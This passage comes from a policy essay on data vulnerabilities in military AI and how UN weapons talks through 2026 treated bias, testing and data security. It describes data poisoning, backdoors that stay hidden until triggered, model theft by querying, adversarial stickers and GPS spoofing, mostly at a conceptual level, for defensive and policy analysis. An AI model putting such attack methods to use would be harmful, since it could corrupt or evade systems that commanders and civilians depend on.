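Kostopoulos treats spoofing as a way to create noise, meaningless data that confuse an algorithm. But spoofing can also supply precise false data. Russian equipment in the Kaliningrad region jams and spoofs GPS and affects the flight paths of Ukrainian attack drones, according to Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026). Livingstone (2026) reports in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* that Lithuania has accused Russia of steering Ukrainian drones into NATO territory. Lithuania is not a neutral witness, but such steering would be more serious than confusion. A spoofed drone may appear to be on course, whereas a commander whose drone loses its signal at least knows that something is wrong.

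These attacks can work on any drone that relies on the signal, whether or not it uses machine learning. They are good evidence that armies attack each other's data, but they are little help in judging how often anyone attacks the learning itself.

### Stolen data

Kostopoulos expects enemies to steal training data and classifiers. With these, they could predict how a weapon will react to a given input and decide which part of the data chain to attack next. Vassilev and colleagues also say that stealing a model is often a step towards other attacks. They discuss ways to learn about a model by sending it many queries. These methods suit an online service better than a weapon, unless the enemy has captured the weapon.

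The road-sign studies give some idea of how much access to a model helps an attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to their classifiers, while Wang and colleagues had to design their stickers on substitute models because the carmakers keep their software secret. But access does not explain the whole gap in results. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the cars' memory, some attacks that had seemed 50 to 90% effective turned out to be at most 6.6% effective, even with full access to the model.

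An enemy who steals the training data may be able to evade the system without using stickers. If the data contains no examples of snow, for instance, the enemy can move its tanks when it snows. Kostopoulos does not make this point, but it strengthens her case for guarding training data. It also complicates calls for more openness, because a published list of untested conditions would help the enemy as well as the commander.

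### Evidence from military systems

There is no publicly documented case of an enemy poisoning a fielded military AI system. The cases in the NIST taxonomy are all civilian. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says in its *SABER* programme description that poisoning, evasion and model theft "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". It calls the risks to AI on the battlefield "largely unknown".

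This is only weak reassurance, because a good backdoor shows no sign until its trigger appears, and an army that found one would have reasons to keep quiet. The Pentagon had also not looked very hard. When DARPA announced the programme in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), its programme manager said there was no well-developed way to check AI systems already in use for such weaknesses.

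The 24-month programme is meant to build a team that attacks the Pentagon's own ground and air vehicles to find their weaknesses. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports that BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract for part of the work. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the test aircraft carries ordinary and thermal cameras, and the team must consider effects on several sensors. This is harder than fooling one camera with a stop sign, because a printed pattern that fools an ordinary camera may not change the engine heat that a thermal camera detects.

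Real attackers may also use simpler methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent pages was unsure about. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing special patterns. The battlefield equivalent would be a tarpaulin or a decoy.

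## What the UN talks did with data after 2019

There are few signs of the primer in UNIDIR's later work. UNIDIR includes it in a list of its papers on autonomous weapons and military AI, with a summary that repeats Kostopoulos's complaint that data is neglected. The newest papers on the list date from 2023, so UNIDIR still counted the primer as part of its work on the subject four years later, though this doesn't show that any diplomat had read it.

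Spazian and colleagues had an obvious occasion to use the primer in 2021, when they matched UNIDIR's research to the GGE's agenda to support the group's discussions. Their sections on definitions, technical characteristics, human control and responsibility do not cite Kostopoulos. They rely on *Known Unknowns* for data failures and on the 2018 primer for bias, which was reasonable because both papers cover those subjects in more depth than she does. But the findings in those sections include nothing on poisoned or stolen data, where she had more to offer.

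UNIDIR returned to data in 2023 with a primer on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones and can replace them in training. By then a delegate could have learned about data problems from several UNIDIR papers. So if a later UN text resembles Kostopoulos's argument, that alone is poor evidence that she influenced it.

### From data spoofing to bias

The GGE wrote the clearest CCW language on attacks against data in 2018, so the primer cannot have prompted it. Under one of the 11 guiding principles, states that develop or acquire new weapons should consider cyber-security "against hacking or data spoofing", along with physical security and the risk that terrorists get hold of the weapons. The wording would cover an enemy who breaks into a store of labelled images, but not obviously a contractor's employee who mislabels them on purpose. It also doesn't specify how much protection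 is enough.

The talks paid more attention to bias. The GGE's 2019 report mentioned "biases in the data sets used to train the machine" in its discussion of weapon characteristics. According to Spazian and colleagues, the chair of the 2020 session raised the issue again. In 2024 a group of states submitted a working paper on bias. That year the GGE's new chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, started the rolling text, a draft of elements for a possible instrument. He built it from states' proposals and revised it until 2026.

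The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, mentions data only once. Under this text, states should take measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, "unintended bias, including bias in ...". The next line covers automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

The bias line uses "should", which is weaker than the "must" and "prohibited" found elsewhere in the same draft. It also comes under a heading that separates these measures from states' legal obligations. A state that ignored biased data would not break a rule by doing so, although it could still break IHL if the weapon then attacked civilians.

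The December version also added "prevent" and dropped "detect". Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the earlier text had asked states to "detect, correct or mitigate" bias and had mentioned AI models. Adding "prevent" is useful because a gap in the data, such as a lack of snow pictures, is easier to fix before training than after the system is in use. But an army has to detect a bias before it can reduce it, and detection is often the hard part. Losing the reference to AI models probably matters less, since "unintended bias" is broad enough to include them.

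The line could also be read to cover poisoned labels, because the army that trains on them never intended the resulting bias. Even on that reading, it would not cover stolen data or jammed signals. The usual measures against bias, such as collecting more varied images, would also do little to stop an intruder.

### Data problems under other names

Some paragraphs of the December text are relevant to data without mentioning it. Under one, states should test LAWS, including through realistic simulations of their use, so that operators and commanders understand the weapons' limitations. By July 2026 the draft covered testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The tester in the earlier snow example did not test in such varied conditions. States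 had therefore come closer to addressing distribution shift than Kostopoulos had, though they did not use the term.

The December draft would also ban the use of LAWS if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. This seems to conflict with Holland Michel's claim that some data failures are impossible to anticipate. If every possible error counted, the ban might rule out all LAWS.

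But a commander can limit the effects of an error without knowing what the error will be. The draft lists ways to do this, including limits on the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks. A weapon that hunts warships for one hour in an empty stretch of sea has few chances to harm civilians by mistake, even if its training data were poor. These limits are probably a better safeguard against unknown data problems than the line on bias, because they do not require anyone to find the problem first.

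Under another paragraph, states should ensure that a weapon system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement, "including through real-time machine learning". This would close one route for data poisoning, through what the system learns during a mission, but engineers could still retrain the software on footage of enemy decoys.

The draft also partly addresses this by saying that states should review any modification that significantly affects how a LAWS identifies targets, to make sure it still complies with IHL. Retraining could easily count as one. Maven is not a LAWS under the draft's description, but its overnight retraining for Ukraine suggests how little time reviewers might have.

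### What campaigners and governments wanted

In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE's March session, Stop Killer Robots asked states to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the heading above the bias line so that the measures themselves would become binding. The campaign also preferred the term "algorithmic bias". It argued that developers can reduce bias but never eliminate it, and gave this as a reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

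Reaching Critical Will's *Presentation on the legal and humanitarian implications of bias in military AI* makes the more sweeping charge that the world's largest AI producers are rejecting attempts to mitigate bias. If that is even partly true, a voluntary provision will achieve little, because it relies on the developers' cooperation.

The ICRC wants the same ban for reasons that have more to do with law. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations, because soldiers may be wounded or surrendering. Sensor data add to this difficulty, since a wounded soldier may look much the same on a thermal image as one who is about to fire.

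The ICRC also wants to restrict LAWS to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus looks the same throughout but the right label changes, as with the pickup trucks earlier. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object.

This proposal would probably do more about bad data than any other under discussion, though the ICRC does not present it as a data measure. It would prevent the use of LAWS against many of the objects whose status a sensor cannot detect. An earlier version of the rolling text included the restriction, but the July draft did not. The ICRC's list of elements that states had to keep does not mention bias.

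Some governments objected to any new rules. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records Russia's reasons. The Russian delegate said there was no convincing argument for new restrictions because international humanitarian law already applies, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The delegate also argued that lethal autonomous weapons systems could reduce harm in war.

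That last argument depends on data, because a weapon that might spare more civilians than a soldier would in places resembling its training images might spare fewer elsewhere. Russia's claim could therefore be right about one campaign and wrong about the next, so it is a poor argument against rules on testing.

American objections focused on human control. The United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Neither the Russian nor the American argument is about bias in data, so a state could accept both and still agree to check its training sets.

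On the last day of the GGE's talks, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that nobody should read the final report as "requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate added that the report created no new legal obligations and should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The December draft had not required anyone to share data, so Türkiye was guarding against a later interpretation.

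### The final report and the Review Conference

In den Bosch issued a new rolling text on 5 June 2026, a draft final report on 7 July and a revised draft on 3 September, according to UNODA (2026). The references to bias were still there at the start of the last session. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged states to keep them, along with the provisions on making weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

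Two days later the chair acknowledged that some delegations objected to terms in one paragraph because IHL has no agreed version of them and states interpret them differently. He probably meant those four words. He kept the paragraph and added clarifications, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. Armenia's delegate welcomed the draft's "safeguards concerning reliability and bias".

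The GGE adopted its report by consensus that Friday night. The report no longer contained the references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The organization blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, but does not say which state insisted on which cut.

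The line on bias was probably kept. Human Rights Watch had asked states to keep it only a few days earlier, and does not include it in its list of what was removed. Armenia's praise is weaker evidence, because its delegate praised the safeguards on reliability in the same sentence, and the references to those were gone by the weekend.

If the line did survive, it lost the useful references to traceability, reliability, and design and development that had accompanied it. Traceability would help an investigator follow a bad strike back to a mislabelled image. An army would measure reliability to find out whether its efforts against bias had worked. Developers collect and label most training data during design and development. However, the chair told the preparatory meeting that the report still includes measures for various stages of a weapon's life, and a requirement that people can understand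 the weapon's expected effects in different circumstances.

The chair also recorded a distinction between a particular formation that personnel have selected themselves and a class of targets from which the system chooses. A weapon that searches for any tank falls within the group's working description of LAWS. If software marks a column of vehicles and an officer then selects that column for attack, the weapon may fall outside that description, even if the software misidentified the vehicles.

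The GGE recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November endorse these elements and decide by consensus what should happen next. By then 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, but the CCW works by consensus. Austria's delegate had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the open issues.

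Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, proposed starting negotiations. The conference instead agreed on 21 November to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether any measures would be binding, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty.

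### Official answers to the primer's five questions

Kostopoulos ended with five questions for policymakers. Even a complete answer from the GGE would leave out most decision-support tools.

She asks who should set standards for the data that military systems use. The CCW texts name nobody, so in practice each state sets its own. Bias is a deviation from some standard, so states that agree to reduce it without agreeing on the standard may have promised different things. One army might check whether its images cover every season, while another might check only that the labels are correct.

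The standards may end up in purchase contracts. According to UNODA, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute presented a report at a side event during the March session on military procurement, the stage when armies specify how people will interact with a system and carry out legal reviews. An army could also require images from particular climates at that stage, but other states would not share that standard or be able to see it.

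On secrecy, she asks how militaries can show that they have reduced the risks of systems whose workings they will not reveal. Under the December text, states test and review their own weapons and investigate possible violations through internal mechanisms, so outsiders have to trust the results. States may exchange "relevant practices" on legal reviews, but only voluntarily and taking account of national security and commercial secrets.

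Türkiye's statement shows how hard it would be to go further. But a state could still describe how it tests for bias, or let an ally's experts examine the data in private, without publishing the data set.

The CCW texts only partly address openness about the legal basis for using data and predictive software. Under the December draft, states should review whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, but they need not publish the review or announce that they have done one. Türkiye added that each state should carry out reviews according to its own obligations, and noted that it has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains an explicit duty to review new weapons. The December draft does not settle whether more openness would be desirable.

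The most practical of her questions is whether commanders should get some indicator of the quality of the data behind a system's output. States have agreed on many related measures. The December draft includes training, guidance and understandable interfaces to help people understand what a weapon can and cannot do, but it does not include a data-quality indicator. Even an understandable interface can show an officer a high-confidence identification of a vehicle when that type of vehicle was never in the training data.

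The wording about effects "in different circumstances" could become the basis for an indicator for the commander. Test results broken down by terrain and weather would provide a rough one without any new technology. But an army could also satisfy the wording with a general warning in a manual.

The best official answer to her final question, on the security of the data chain, is the guiding principle on hacking and data spoofing, which predates the question. That principle still stands, but the December text has no equivalent and contains nothing on who should protect labelled images at a contractor's office. The omission is strange, because data security should be easier to agree on than openness, since an army can guard its training data without showing them to anyone.
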